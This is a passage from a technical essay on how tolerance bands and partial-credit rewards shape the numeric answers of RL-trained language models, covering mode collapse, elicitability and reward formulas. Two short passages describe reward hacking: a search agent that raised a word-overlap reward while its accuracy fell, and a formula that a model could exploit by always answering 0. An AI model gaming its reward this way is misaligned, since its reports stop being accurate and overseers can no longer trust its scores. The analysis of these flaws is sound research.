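wherever the report lies. The earlier derivation therefore carries over with $\ln y$ in place of $y$. The best report puts a fixed window over the most crowded stretch of the logarithm's distribution. The density of $\ln y$ is $y f(y)$, so large values count for more than they do under an absolute band.

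Medical statisticians have used this kind of band to score predictions of how long patients will live. Henderson, Jones and Stare (2001), in *Accuracy of point predictions in survival analysis*, recommended counting a prediction as accurate if it is within a chosen factor of the truth. With a factor of two, a prediction of 2 months is accurate if the patient dies between 1 and 4 months later. Gneiting points out that the best prediction under this rule is the midpoint of a modal interval for the logarithm of the lifetime. Henderson and colleagues also argued that even the optimal predictions are poor under standard survival models with realistic settings, so the best-placed band can still miss the actual lifetime most of the time.

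A lognormal belief, in which $\ln y$ is normally distributed, shows the difference between the two kinds of band. If a model's belief has a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, about two thirds of its probability lies between 37 and 272. The long upper tail pulls the mean up to 165, and the mode is 37. The table gives the hit probability of the median, mean and mode under two graders.

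| Report | Absolute tolerance of 5 | Relative tolerance of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (mode) | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| 100 (median) | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 165 (mean) | 2.1% | 3.5% |

At 100, the absolute and relative bands are almost the same, since 5% of 100 is 5. Away from 100, they reward different answers. The expected reward is highest near the mode for the absolute band and near the median for the relative band, because the distribution of the logarithm peaks there.

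The best report under the absolute band has a simple formula. On a log scale, this lognormal density happens to be symmetric around its mode $m$, so the two ends of the window have equal density when $(x-t)(x+t) = m^2$. The best report is therefore

$$x = \sqrt{m^2 + t^2}.$$

With a tolerance of 5, the best report is 37.1. The tolerance would have to be 93 either side for the median to be the best report, and the grader would then accept almost anything from 7 to 193.

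The train example changes just as much. With the same exponential belief and a relative tolerance of 5%, the best report is about 39.9 minutes, close to the mean, which earns the reward 3.7% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 minutes, the best report is 5 minutes. Two developers could train on the same alerts and both set the tolerance to "5", one meaning percent and the other minutes, and reward forecasts that differ by a factor of eight.

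A rule that combines relative and absolute tolerances can behave like either one. Python's isclose function accepts a gap within the larger of the two. If a developer set them to 5% and 5 minutes, the absolute tolerance would apply to delays of up to about 100 minutes. Most delays fall in that range, so the best report would still be 5 minutes.

The formula above measures the gap relative to the reference, but isclose measures it relative to whichever number is larger. *PEP 485* (Barker, 2015), which proposed adding the function to Python, considered both. Barker wrote that scaling to the known value is more appropriate for checking whether a computed value is within some percentage of it, as a grader does. But the proposal adopted the symmetric test, partly so that users wouldn't need to think about the order of the two numbers. The version in NumPy, a numerical library, scales the relative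 part of the tolerance to its second argument, so a developer who puts the model's answer second gets a tolerance that grows with the size of that answer.

This hardly matters for small tolerances. Barker calculated that the allowance under the symmetric test and one scaled to the smaller number differ in proportion to the square of the tolerance. For two numbers near 10 at the edge of a 10% band, the allowances are 1.0 and 0.9. At the default setting of one part in a billion, the difference is too small for the computer to represent. The table gives the best report for the lognormal belief under each rule.

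| Tolerance measured against | Best report at 5% | Best report at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | 99.9 | 86.6 |
| The larger number (isclose) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The model's answer | 100.1 | 115.5 |

A 50% tolerance in isclose is the same as Henderson and colleagues' factor of two. The choice of denominator noticeably changes the best report only at tolerances this wide.

### Why the spread of answers disappears

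So far the model has given a single report. During training it samples its answers, so it has a probability $\pi(x)$ of giving each one. Its expected reward is the average of the hit probabilities, weighted by how often it gives each report:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,H(x).$$

This expression is linear in $\pi$. It averages $H(x)$ over reports, so it can't exceed the largest $H(x)$, and any probability on a report with a lower $H(x)$ reduces it. If only reward counts, the best policy puts all its probability on the report with the highest $H(x)$, or divides it among reports that tie for highest.

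Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, made this argument about language models in general. They call the result distribution collapse and attribute it to the objective, which gives no credit for preserving a range of outputs, rather than to a failure of training. It would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. One drawback they mention is losing the model's full distribution, which can be used to measure its uncertainty. For numeric answers, the number stops varying, but the wording can still vary because many different texts end in the same number.

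In the train example, a model could express its uncertainty honestly by sampling each answer from its belief distribution. Half its answers would be under 27.7 minutes, and about 8% would be over 100. With a 5-minute tolerance, this model would earn the reward 11.8% of the time. It would earn the reward more often by always reporting the median, and about twice as often by always reporting 5 minutes.

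Once the model's answers have collapsed to a single value, sampling it many times doesn't reveal how sure it is. It answers "5" every time, both for an alert with little information and for one about a routine 5-minute stop. Brehmer and Gneiting describe the modal interval as a statistic of location only. Its length is fixed in advance, so its position doesn't directly show how spread out the belief is.

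A tolerance isn't the sole culprit here. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* makes the same complaint about squared error when the grader scores each sample separately. If a model draws its report $X$ independently of the outcome $Y$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}X - \mathbb{E}Y)^2.$$

The first term penalizes variation in the model's answers, and the model can bring it to zero by always reporting the mean. Any reward that scores one number at a time pushes the model toward a single answer, and the choice of score determines which answer that is.

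Fang and colleagues argue that exact matching is a poor fit for delays in their transit experiment, and describe a reward that gives credit within a tolerance band and smoothly penalises larger errors. As a result, they write, "the model learns distributions that are accurate for early incident duration." This is doubtful, because their reward still scores each number separately and so the linear formula applies. A model that fully maximised the reward would learn, for each kind of alert, the single number with the highest average reward.

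In the example with 100 and 108, every report from 102.6 to 105 always passes, so the model could spread its answers over that range without losing reward. That spread would reflect the overlap between the two bands, not the model's doubt about which candidate is right. It may also not last. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses an idealised learner that adjusts its preferences by gradient ascent on expected reward. Each answer's update is proportional to its current probability multiplied by its advantage over the average. If 103 and 104 earn the same reward but the model starts out giving 104 slightly more often, 104 gets the larger update and its lead over 103 grows. Which of several equally rewarded numbers survives therefore depends on the model's initial probabilities.

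Training does reduce variation in practice, although the evidence comes mostly from tasks with exact answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised the average confidence of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links such overconfidence to a loss of entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. Adding an entropy bonus to the reward made overconfidence less likely, and adding an entropy penalty made it more likely. These results fit the prediction that spread disappears, but they can't show which number a model settles on, because the experiments didn't compare tolerances.

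The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can preserve some of the spread in that model's answers. How much it preserves depends on the penalty's strength, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that weak penalties still tend to favour concentrated distributions.

### Several attempts

Variation becomes somewhat useful again if a model gets several attempts and needs only one to succeed. Ordinary training on several samples doesn't reward variation in this way. When Fang and colleagues drew eight answers to an alert, the grader scored each one separately, so a model gained nothing by making its answers cover different possibilities.

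With $k$ attempts and a reward for any hit, the best set of guesses is the one whose windows together cover the most probability. Overlap between windows reduces this coverage, because a delay that falls in two windows counts only once. For the exponential belief and a 5-minute tolerance, the best three guesses are 5, 15 and 25 minutes. Their windows cover 0 to 30 minutes, so at least one guess succeeds 52.8% of the time. Guessing 5 three times succeeds only 22.1% of the time. Three independent draws from the belief distribution succeed 30.2% of the time, much less often than the best set, because their windows often overlap or land in the thin upper tail.

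The guesses in the planned set must depend on one another. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) defines its problem so that a policy may choose its $k$ responses jointly. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) studies a similar setting, in which a model generates many candidates and selects $k$ to submit, aiming to maximise the chance that at least one of them is correct.

*RSPO* (2025) explains how allowing several attempts changes training. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being right, ten independent attempts all fail less than once in a thousand times. Making the successful answer more likely then gains almost nothing, so it is better to put that probability on other answers. Under the ordinary single-attempt reward, an increase above 50% would be worth as much as an equal increase anywhere else. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) tested this on 12,000 mathematics problems,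 training models for one, four or eight attempts. For each number of attempts used in evaluation, the best model was the one trained for that number or the nearest to it.

The spread of answers that earns the most reward over several attempts is still not a reliable guide to what a model believes. Suppose a model gives one answer a 70% chance and another, far away, a 30% chance, and must draw its attempts independently. With one attempt, it should always give the first answer. With two, the best mix happens to match its belief, at 70 to 30. With ten, the best mix is about 52 to 48, although the model's belief hasn't changed.

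## The case that landing within the tolerance is the real goal

A model that answers "5 minutes" when its median is 27.7 looks biased only if the goal was to report the median. Suppose a dispatcher can reserve a relief crew for a single 10-minute slot. If the stalled train starts moving during the slot, the crew takes it over and the timetable recovers. Otherwise, the dispatcher has wasted the reservation. A reward of 1 within 5 minutes and 0 outside matches this dispatcher's actual payoff. Under the exponential belief with a mean of 40 minutes, a slot centred on 5 minutes works far more often than one centred on the median. Reporting 5 gives a larger average error, but that doesn't matter to the dispatcher, because a miss by 6 minutes wastes the slot just as a miss by 60 does.

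On this view, the tolerance band describes what the user needs, so the model should report the midpoint of the modal interval. A model whose estimate moves to 5 minutes during training has learned to give the user what they need, so the shift is not a distortion.

### The one score that fits

Statisticians call a feature of a distribution elicitable if some score always gives its best average to the forecaster who reports that feature. The mean and the median are both elicitable, and each has a large family of suitable scores. By the theorem of Brehmer and Gneiting, the modal midpoint has only the pass/fail score and trivial variations of it, which they call "a rather special situation." They treat two scores $S$ and $S'$ as equivalent if

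$$S'(x,y) = c\,S(x,y) + h(y), \qquad c > 0,$$

where $x$ is the report and $y$ the outcome. The term $h(y)$ lets a developer add, for example, a bonus for every delay that turns out to be longer than an hour, whatever the model predicted. Such a bonus doesn't affect which report is best.

The theorem rules out some edits that look just as harmless. A developer who thinks long delays matter more might reward each hit in proportion to the length of the delay. The best window is then the one with the most area under $y f(y)$ instead of $f(y)$, and in the running example the best report jumps from 5 minutes to about 40. Adding credit for near misses also changes the best report for at least some beliefs, so a developer who wants the modal midpoint can't soften the edges of the band to make learning easier without losing the guarantee.

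The guarantee has to hold for a broad class of beliefs. For continuous quantities, this class includes every density on a bounded range. If a model's beliefs were always symmetric around a single peak, squared error would lead to the same report, and the developer would have more choice.

A user could also fix the probability instead of the width, and ask for the shortest span that contains the delay with 80% probability. For the exponential belief, that span runs from 0 to about 64 minutes. It is also the most probable 64-minute span, so the two requests have the same answer. But Brehmer and Gneiting proved that no score elicits the shortest interval over the kinds of distributions that matter in practice. This favours the view that landing within the tolerance is the real goal, because a grader can at least reward the best answer when the width is fixed.

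### Why narrowing the band doesn't deliver the mode

Some users want the single most likely value. For whole numbers, they can get it by narrowing the band until only an exact match is rewarded. Exact matching elicits the mode, and it is essentially the only score that does.

For a continuous quantity, no band width reliably elicits the mode. Any band wider than zero elicits the modal midpoint, which may lie some distance from the peak. With a band of zero width, the chance of a hit is zero for every report, so all reports earn the same expected reward. Gneiting wrote in 2010 that he didn't know whether some other score could elicit the mode. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, answered that none can if the distribution may have any density. The argument depends on peaks that are very tall but so thin that they hold almost no probability. We may never see an outcome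 near such a peak, however many we collect, and outcomes are the only information about the distribution that a score uses.

Beliefs about train delays don't have spikes like that. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, considered only continuous densities with a single peak and found that still no score elicits the mode. Their proof doesn't need thin spikes. Suppose delays are spread almost evenly between 10 and 20 minutes, with a very slight rise towards 12. The mode is 12, so a score that elicits the mode must favour a report of 12 over 18. If the slight rise is towards 18 instead, the score must favour 18. As the rise shrinks, both distributions approach the same even spread, so 12 and 18 must earn the same average score under that spread. Repeating the argument for every pair of reports and every interval around them shows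 that the score must treat all reports alike.

Some quantities that no score elicits directly can be elicited indirectly. For the variance, a forecaster can report the mean and the mean of the squares, each of which has its own score, and the variance can be calculated from those two numbers. But *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) shows that no finite list of elicitable quantities determines the mode, provided that they meet a technical condition that ordinary means and quantiles satisfy. This holds even if the distribution is a mixture of bell curves. The same is true of the modal midpoint, so although the pass/fail score elicits it directly, a developer can't calculate it from a finite list of reported means and quantiles.

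Narrow bands also make the best report hard to find from data. Dearborn and Frongillo repeated a simulation by Heinrich, drawing 10,000 values from a distribution with a narrow peak near −2 and a broad peak near 2 that is about 3% lower. They looked for the window that contained the most values. This window was nearer the taller peak in only 447 of 1,000 trials with a half-width of 0.1, and in 431 with a half-width of 0.001. It probably falls near the broad peak so often because that peak has more places where a few extra values can land together by chance.

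With a half-width of 0.5, the fullest window was near the broad peak in all 1,000 trials. A direct calculation shows that 19.6% of the probability lies within 0.5 of the broad peak and 17.7% within 0.5 of the narrow one, so the broad peak is the correct answer for a band that wide. Dearborn and Frongillo count these trials as failures to find the modal midpoint as well as the mode, which seems to be a mistake.

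How much these errors matter depends on the goal. At a half-width of 0.1, the best windows at the two peaks hold 4.1% and 4.0% of the probability. Choosing the wrong peak therefore lowers the chance of landing within the tolerance by only about 0.1 percentage points, but it gives someone who wants the mode a number that is off by 4.

### Software estimates within 25%

Researchers who predict how much work a software project will take have long judged their methods by pred(25), the percentage of estimates within 25% of the actual figure. *What accuracy statistics really measure* (Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues, 2001) describes it as one of the field's two most common measures, along with the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE), which averages the size of each error as a fraction of the actual figure. Researchers conventionally considered a method good if at least 75% of its estimates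 fell within the 25% margin. *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques* (2025) still uses pred(25) as one of its evaluation criteria.

Kitchenham and colleagues point out that pred(25) gives the same score to a method whose predictions are off by 26% and one whose predictions are off by 260%. That is appropriate for the dispatcher with one slot to fill, but harder to justify for a software manager, who has to pay for the overrun.

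The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Kitchenham and colleagues used three methods to predict the effort of 81 projects from their size. On pred(25), ordinary regression and median regression each scored 42 and regression on logarithms scored 37, all far below the customary target of 75. On MMRE, where lower is better, regression on logarithms did best with 0.599, followed by median regression with 0.652 and ordinary regression with 0.697.

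Part of the reason may be that different reports score best under the two measures. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022), in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, showed that if effort is roughly lognormal, MMRE is a proper measure for estimates of the mode but not of the median or mean. A 25% band has a fixed width on the logarithmic scale, so the best report is near the median. For the lognormal belief from the previous section, with a median of 100 and a mode of 37, the best report is 37 under MMRE and about 97 under pred(25). This fits *Evaluating Pred(p) and standardized accuracy criteria in software development effort estimation* (2018), which found that the share within a margin is less biased towards underestimates than other measures that use relative error. For anyone who wanted a median, pass/fail scoring was therefore less distorting than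 MMRE here.

Kitchenham and colleagues would also have measured the margin against the estimate instead of the actual figure. A manager planning a project has only the estimate, and wants to know how far the actual figure may be on either side of it. That change moves the best report from 97 to about 103. The difference is small, but the change is made for a good reason, because it is based on how someone will use the number.

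### Matching the band to the user

The view holds only if the grader's band matches the user's. Suppose a second dispatcher can use any forecast that is right to within 20 minutes. The model trained on the 5-minute band reports 5 minutes, which is ideal for a user with that tolerance but close enough for this dispatcher only 46.5% of the time. The median would be close enough 52.1% of the time, and the best report for this dispatcher, 20 minutes, would be close enough 63.2% of the time.

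Even a tolerance band based on people's own judgement may not match how much they benefit from a prediction. Henderson and colleagues based their factor of two for survival predictions on what most people would accept as reasonably accurate. By this standard, a prediction of 2 months is accurate whether the patient lives for 1 month or 4. But a patient who plans for 2 months may leave important things undone if they live for only 1, or run short of money if they live for 4.

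Errors in one direction are also often worse than errors in the other. Kitchenham and colleagues note that in software, overestimates are usually less serious than underestimates. A band that extends equally far in both directions doesn't account for that difference, and a project manager who fears an overrun needs a higher number than the midpoint of the most probable band.

Users also have to know what the number means. A passenger who reads "5 minutes" will probably take it as a typical length, although most such delays last longer. It would be fair to say that the delay has only a 22% chance of lasting 0 to 10 minutes, though every other 10-minute span is less likely.

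Defenders can reply that these are faults in how developers choose and explain the band. One remedy is to state the tolerance in the question, which follows Gneiting's advice to tell forecasters how they will be scored. In principle, a model trained on questions with many stated tolerances could learn to answer 5 for the first dispatcher and 20 for the second. But someone must know how the answer will be used before asking, and the remedy leaves a problem for anyone who uses the same answers for more than one purpose.

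### Adding up the answers

Under a 5-minute band, the best forecast for each of 100 delays is 5 minutes. A transit agency that adds up these forecasts to budget for overtime gets 500 minutes, but the expected total is 4,000. If the delays are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 400 minutes, and the chance that it is 500 or less is below one in $10^{50}$.

For a single delay, the report is 35 minutes below the mean. That is less than the delay's standard deviation of 40 minutes, so we can learn little about the shortfall from one outcome. Over $n$ delays, the total shortfall grows to $35n$ minutes, while the standard deviation of the total delay grows only to $40\sqrt{n}$, because long and short delays partly cancel out. The shortfall exceeds the standard deviation by the second delay and is almost nine times as large by the hundredth.

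Adding medians also gives a total that is too low. In general, only means can be added safely, as *When 2 + 2 should be 5* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2022) explains in a study of time predictions. A relative tolerance of 5% would give a total close to 4,000 in this example, but only because the best report under that tolerance for an exponential belief happens to be near the mean. For the lognormal belief, the total would be about 40% too low.

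People also make this mistake when no grader is involved. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that professionals with estimation experience gave totals inconsistent with their estimates for the individual tasks, and traced the inconsistency to adding estimates that can't validly be summed. Slides from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, give an example with ten pieces of software work that will each most likely take 10 hours, and five supporting activities that each add 20% to the sum. Adding the most likely figures gives 200 hours, but the mean of the total is 251 hours, and there is a 90% chance that the total will exceed 215.

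The difference between the most likely cost and the mean can be large. An example in GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, guidance from the US government's audit office, lists a minimum, most likely and maximum cost for seven parts of an unmanned aircraft. The most likely costs add up to \$77 million per aircraft, or \$2.47 billion for 32. If each cost follows a triangular distribution between its limits, which GAO describes as typical for cost risk simulations, the mean is about \$82 million per aircraft, or \$2.63 billion for all 32. Software accounts for most of the \$165 million difference, because its maximum is \$17 million above its most likely cost and its minimum is only \$3 million below.

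The agency could avoid the problem by asking the model for the total directly. Under the same 5-minute band, the best report for the sum of 100 delays is about 3,960 minutes, close to the mean, because a sum of many independent delays is nearly symmetric. But that answer doesn't give the total for 30 of the delays, or for those on a single line. An agency that stored a mean for each delay could work out any of these totals by adding the means.

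## The case for partial credit for near misses

Developers usually add partial credit because, under a pass/fail grader, a model learns nothing from a question if all its sampled answers miss. Suppose a model draws eight answers to each alert from the exponential belief with a mean of 40 minutes. With a 5-minute tolerance, all eight miss on about 42% of alerts. Widening the tolerance to 10 minutes cuts that to 23%, and widening it to 30 minutes cuts it to 7%, but a 30-minute tolerance gives the same reward to a forecast that is off by 2 minutes as to one that is off by 28.

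Real training runs can waste far more. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. On roughly 70% of steps, every attempt failed and the model didn't change. Verma nearly stopped the run, thinking it had failed, but then checked the log again and saw that the average reward was 0.48 on the steps where some attempts had passed. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a worse case, in which answers were graded against checklists. Under pass/fail scoring, only 21 of 6,000 answers earned any reward, and an answer that met 92% of its checklist got the same zero as a useless one.

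Partial credit separates near misses from distant ones. In the first section's example of a 17-minute delay, pass/fail grading gave an answer of 10 minutes the same score of −0.6 as the highest answer, 60. If the reward instead falls linearly from 1 for a perfect answer to 0 for an error of 30 minutes or more, the average reward for the eight answers is 0.55. After GRPO's standardisation, the answer of 10 scores +0.7 and the answer of 60 scores −1.7.

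OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for customers who fine-tune its models, gives this advice directly: "Produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp." The reason it offers is that a gradually changing score helps the optimiser see which changes matter. (OpenAI is withdrawing graders along with the fine-tuning and evaluation products they belong to, but the advice doesn't depend on the product.)

However, a graded reward with a cut-off doesn't help when every answer misses by too much. If the R-train delay had lasted 90 minutes, all eight answers would have missed by 30 minutes or more and earned 0, just as they would under a 30-minute pass/fail band. For any given cut-off, partial credit and pass/fail give zero to exactly the same answers. But partial credit also ranks the answers inside the band, which lets a developer use a wide band without losing the incentive to be precise.

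### Objections from questions with exact answers

NVIDIA's condition for a graded score is that correctness be a matter of degree. Train delay forecasts meet it, since being off by 3 minutes is better than being off by 30. Most mathematics problems don't, because a closer answer can come from worse reasoning. If the right answer is 42, a model that counts each pair twice and answers 84 is one small correction away from the right method, while a model that guesses 43 may have no method.

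Verma supports partial credit but makes a similar exception for numeric answers, calling them "close to all-or-nothing" and warning that credit for closeness can reward bad reasoning that happens to land near the number. Verma also worries in the book that any graded reward lets the model raise its score without getting more answers right. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent earned credit for words its answer shared with the reference. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

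*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that partial credit can also slow learning. Its experiments trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on instructions with two constraints each, and compared a reward of 0.5 per satisfied constraint with a reward only for satisfying both. The paper suggests that all-or-nothing rewards may work better whenever the model already produces some fully correct outputs. That condition often holds for mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, but it is harder to apply to forecasts of a delay, because no model, however good, can reliably get them right.

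Developers can also waste fewer questions while keeping pass/fail grading by choosing questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does something similar during training. It discards any question whose samples all pass or all fail and draws another, which requires generating more answers. Fang and colleagues used DAPO for many of their transit runs. As they describe it, the filter checks whether each forecast is within the cut-off, even when the reward is graded. It therefore discards alerts on which all eight forecasts fall inside the band, where partial credit could help most.

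### The shapes in use

Let $e$ be the size of the error. The transit experiment used the reward

$$r(e) = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \left(\frac{e}{d}\right)^{a}\right),$$

where $d$ is the cut-off and $a$ controls the shape. At half the cut-off, an answer earns 0.29 if $a$ is 0.5, 0.5 if $a$ is 1 and 0.75 if $a$ is 2. As $a$ grows, the reward stays near 1 for longer and then drops more sharply, until it becomes the pass/fail band. Fang and colleagues define the formula for $a$ of at least 1 but also ran it at 0.5, with cut-offs from 5 minutes to 120. The run with the most forecasts within 5 minutes of the truth used $d = 10$ and $a = 2$.

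They kept the negative of the error, with no cut-off, only as a comparison reward, because delays range so widely that a few enormous errors could destabilise training.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, trained models to read values from charts that have axes but no number labels. They found that people's readings consistently fall within 2% of the true value, and set the reward to reach zero there. With $e$ as the relative error, the printed formula is

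$$r(e) = \left(1 - \frac{e}{0.02}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } e < 0.02.$$

This looks like the transit reward with $a = 2$, but the square is in a different place. A reading that is off by 1% earns 0.25 under the printed formula, but would earn 0.75 if the square applied only to the fraction, as in the transit reward. Zhang and colleagues describe a reward that falls slowly for small errors and faster near the limit, which fits the transit version. The printed formula instead falls fastest right next to the correct answer.

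*M2-Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that estimates sizes and distances from images and videos. Early in training its estimates were so rough that exact matching would have rewarded almost none of them, so the developers used exponential decay:

$$r = \exp\!\left(-2\,\frac{|x-y|}{|y|}\right),$$

where $x$ is the model's estimate and $y$ the reference (the full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero). An estimate that is off by half the true distance earns 0.37. The reward never quite reaches zero, so two bad estimates can always be told apart.

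*CADENCE* (2026) uses a slower decay for mathematics problems, $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the error divided by the absolute value of the reference or 1, whichever is larger. About 49% of the model's answers were correct, and partial credit raised the share that earned a meaningful reward to about 55%.

### Every graded reward is a band of random width

All these formulas describe the same kind of grader. Suppose a pass/fail grader draws its tolerance $T$ at random each time, instead of using a fixed one. An answer with error $e$ passes if $T$ turns out to be at least $e$, so its average reward is

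$$r(e) = P(T \ge e).$$

The converse also holds. Suppose a reward $r(e)$ starts at 1 for a perfect answer, never rises as the error $e$ grows, and eventually falls to 0. (If the reward jumps, it must take the higher value at the jump, as it does under a tolerance that includes its endpoints.) Then $1 - r(e)$ rises from 0 to 1, so it can serve as a cumulative probability distribution. Drawing the tolerance from that distribution gives the original reward on average.

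*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* makes this argument for its reward. It has a language model write programs that solve differential equations, runs each program and compares the solution with a hidden reference. A tolerance that suits one equation may be too strict for another, so the paper treats the right tolerance as unknown and draws it from an exponential distribution. The reward for an error of $e$ is then $\exp(-e/s)$, where $s$ is the average tolerance. The paper chooses the exponential because it assumes least once the average is fixed, and leaves other distributions to future work. The table works out several of them.

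| Reward for error $e$ | How to draw the tolerance | Median tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail at $d$ | Always $d$ | $d$ |
| $1 - e/d$ | Uniformly between 0 and $d$ | $0.5d$ |
| $1 - (e/d)^2$ | The larger of two uniform draws | $0.71d$ |
| $(1 - e/d)^2$ | The smaller of two uniform draws | $0.29d$ |
| $1 - \sqrt{e/d}$ | $d$ times the square of a uniform draw between 0 and 1 | $0.25d$ |
| $\exp(-e/s)$ | From an exponential distribution with mean $s$ | $0.69s$ |
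| $1/(1+e)$ | One over a uniform draw between 0 and 1, minus 1 | 1 |

The third and fourth rows explain the two quadratic rewards. Under the transit version an answer has two chances to pass, and under the printed chart version it has to pass twice. The last row shows how lenient the *CADENCE* reward is. It uses relative errors, so half of the random tolerances would accept an answer twice the reference. In *M2-Reasoning*, the median tolerance is about 35% of the true distance.

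The physics experiment is weaker evidence for partial credit than it may seem. Its baseline rewarded a program for running and returning finite numbers in the right shape, without checking whether the solution was accurate. The graded reward beat that baseline, but a pass/fail test of accuracy might have beaten it too. The task also differs from forecasting a delay, because the equations determine the solution. A perfect program earns the full reward under any of these reward schemes, so partial credit there can change how fast a model learns but not which program is best.

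When the model is uncertain, the choice of shape matters more. The expected reward for a report $x$ is the hit probability averaged over the random tolerances:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_T\big[F(x+T) - F(x-T)\big].$$

Partial credit doesn't change the best point estimate when the model's belief is symmetric and single-peaked, because the same estimate maximises expected reward at every tolerance width. If the belief is lopsided, the best estimate depends on the width, and the estimate that maximises the graded reward is a compromise between them.

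### What each shape pays for

Straight-line credit is the easiest to work out. Suppose the model raises its report by one minute. It gains $1/d$ of reward for every delay up to $d$ minutes above the report, because those errors shrink, and loses $1/d$ for every delay up to $d$ minutes below it. Delays farther away earn nothing before or after. The best report therefore has equal probability on its two sides within the cut-off:

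$$P(x < Y < x+d) = P(x-d < Y < x).$$

In other words, the report is the median of the delays within $d$ minutes of it. For an exponential belief with mean $m$ and a report below $d$, this becomes

$$e^{-x/m}\left(1 - e^{-d/m}\right) = 1 - e^{-x/m}, \quad\text{so}\quad x = m \ln\!\left(2 - e^{-d/m}\right).$$

The best report is always below $d$, so the formula holds for every cut-off. With a mean of 40 minutes, the best report is 8.0 minutes when credit falls to zero at an error of 10 minutes, and 16.9 when it falls to zero at 30. As the cut-off grows, the best report approaches the median, 27.7 minutes.

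The transit reward with $a = 2$ works in the same way, except that larger errors inside the cut-off pull harder. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \;\big|\; |Y - x| < d\,\big],$$

so the report is the mean of the delays within $d$ minutes of it. It equals the true mean only if the cut-off excludes no plausible delay (or if the exclusions happen to balance). The table gives the best report for the same belief at every cut-off Fang and colleagues tried.

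| Cut-off $d$ (minutes) | Pass/fail | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 19.9 |
| 60 | 60 | 18.9 | 23.0 | 29.3 |
| 120 | 120 | 21.0 | 26.7 | 36.8 |
| None | – | 21.4 | 27.7 | 40.0 |

Partial credit brings the report closer to an ordinary best estimate only when combined with a wide cut-off. At a cut-off of 10 minutes, it moves the report further away, because the report that maximizes expected reward is 10 minutes under pass/fail and lower under all three graded rewards. For this belief, the best report is 8.6 minutes under $d = 10$ and $a = 2$, the setting that did best in the transit experiment. As the cut-off widens, the best report under pass/fail rises past the median and then the mean. Under partial credit, the best report levels off at the median with straight-line credit, at the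 mean with $a = 2$, and at 21.4 minutes, which is neither, with $a = 0.5$.

Exponential decay measured in minutes behaves much like straight-line credit, but it has no cut-off, so distant delays keep some influence. For an average tolerance of $s$ minutes other than $m$ itself, the best report is

$$x = \frac{ms}{m-s}\,\ln\frac{m+s}{2s}.$$

With $s = 10$ this is 12.2 minutes, and as $s$ grows it also approaches the median.

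The two readings of the chart reward differ in the same way. Applied to delays with a cut-off of 10 minutes, the printed formula rewards an estimate of 6.3 minutes most, while the version the prose describes favors 8.6. The choice probably matters less for charts, where a model is about as likely to read a bar slightly too high as slightly too low.

The shape of the credit curve matters more when the model is choosing between separate candidates. Suppose it gives 42 a probability of 0.6 and 84 a probability of 0.4, and the cut-off is wide enough to reach from one to the other. Expected credit with $a = 2$ is then highest at 58.8, an answer to which the model gives no probability, while expected straight-line credit is still highest at 42. When the curve has a rounded top, a small error loses almost no credit, so the model gains by moving a little way towards the other candidate. When the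 top is pointed, the first step away loses at least as much credit as any later step of the same size. For questions with exact answers, a developer who wants partial credit should therefore choose a pointed shape, such as straight-line or exponential credit.

### Relative errors favour low answers

*M2-Reasoning* and *CADENCE* both divide the error by the reference, so a positive guess that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. Under the *M2-Reasoning* formula, an estimate of zero gets a reward of 0.135 whatever the true distance is, while an estimate of three times the distance gets 0.018.

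Suppose a model thinks an object is either 100 or 200 centimetres away, with equal probability. An answer of 100 earns 0.68 on average, an answer of 200 earns 0.57, and no answer in between earns more than 0.68. The model should switch to 200 only when it is more than 58% sure that the distance is 200. Relative error produced the same bias towards low estimates in software forecasting.

The formula in *CADENCE* has a worse problem, which is that a model could get at least half of the available closeness credit by answering 0 to every question. If the reference has an absolute value of 1 or more, an answer of 0 has a relative error of exactly 1 and scores 0.5. If the reference is smaller, the score is even higher. *CADENCE* doesn't report that its model did this. It found that only about 12% of wrong answers scored above 0.1. Any number with an error below 900% scores above 0.1, so most of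 the other wrong answers presumably contained no readable number.

Measuring the gap between the logarithms of the answer and the reference avoids this bias, because answers of half and double the reference are then equally wrong.

### Making the median or the mean pay best
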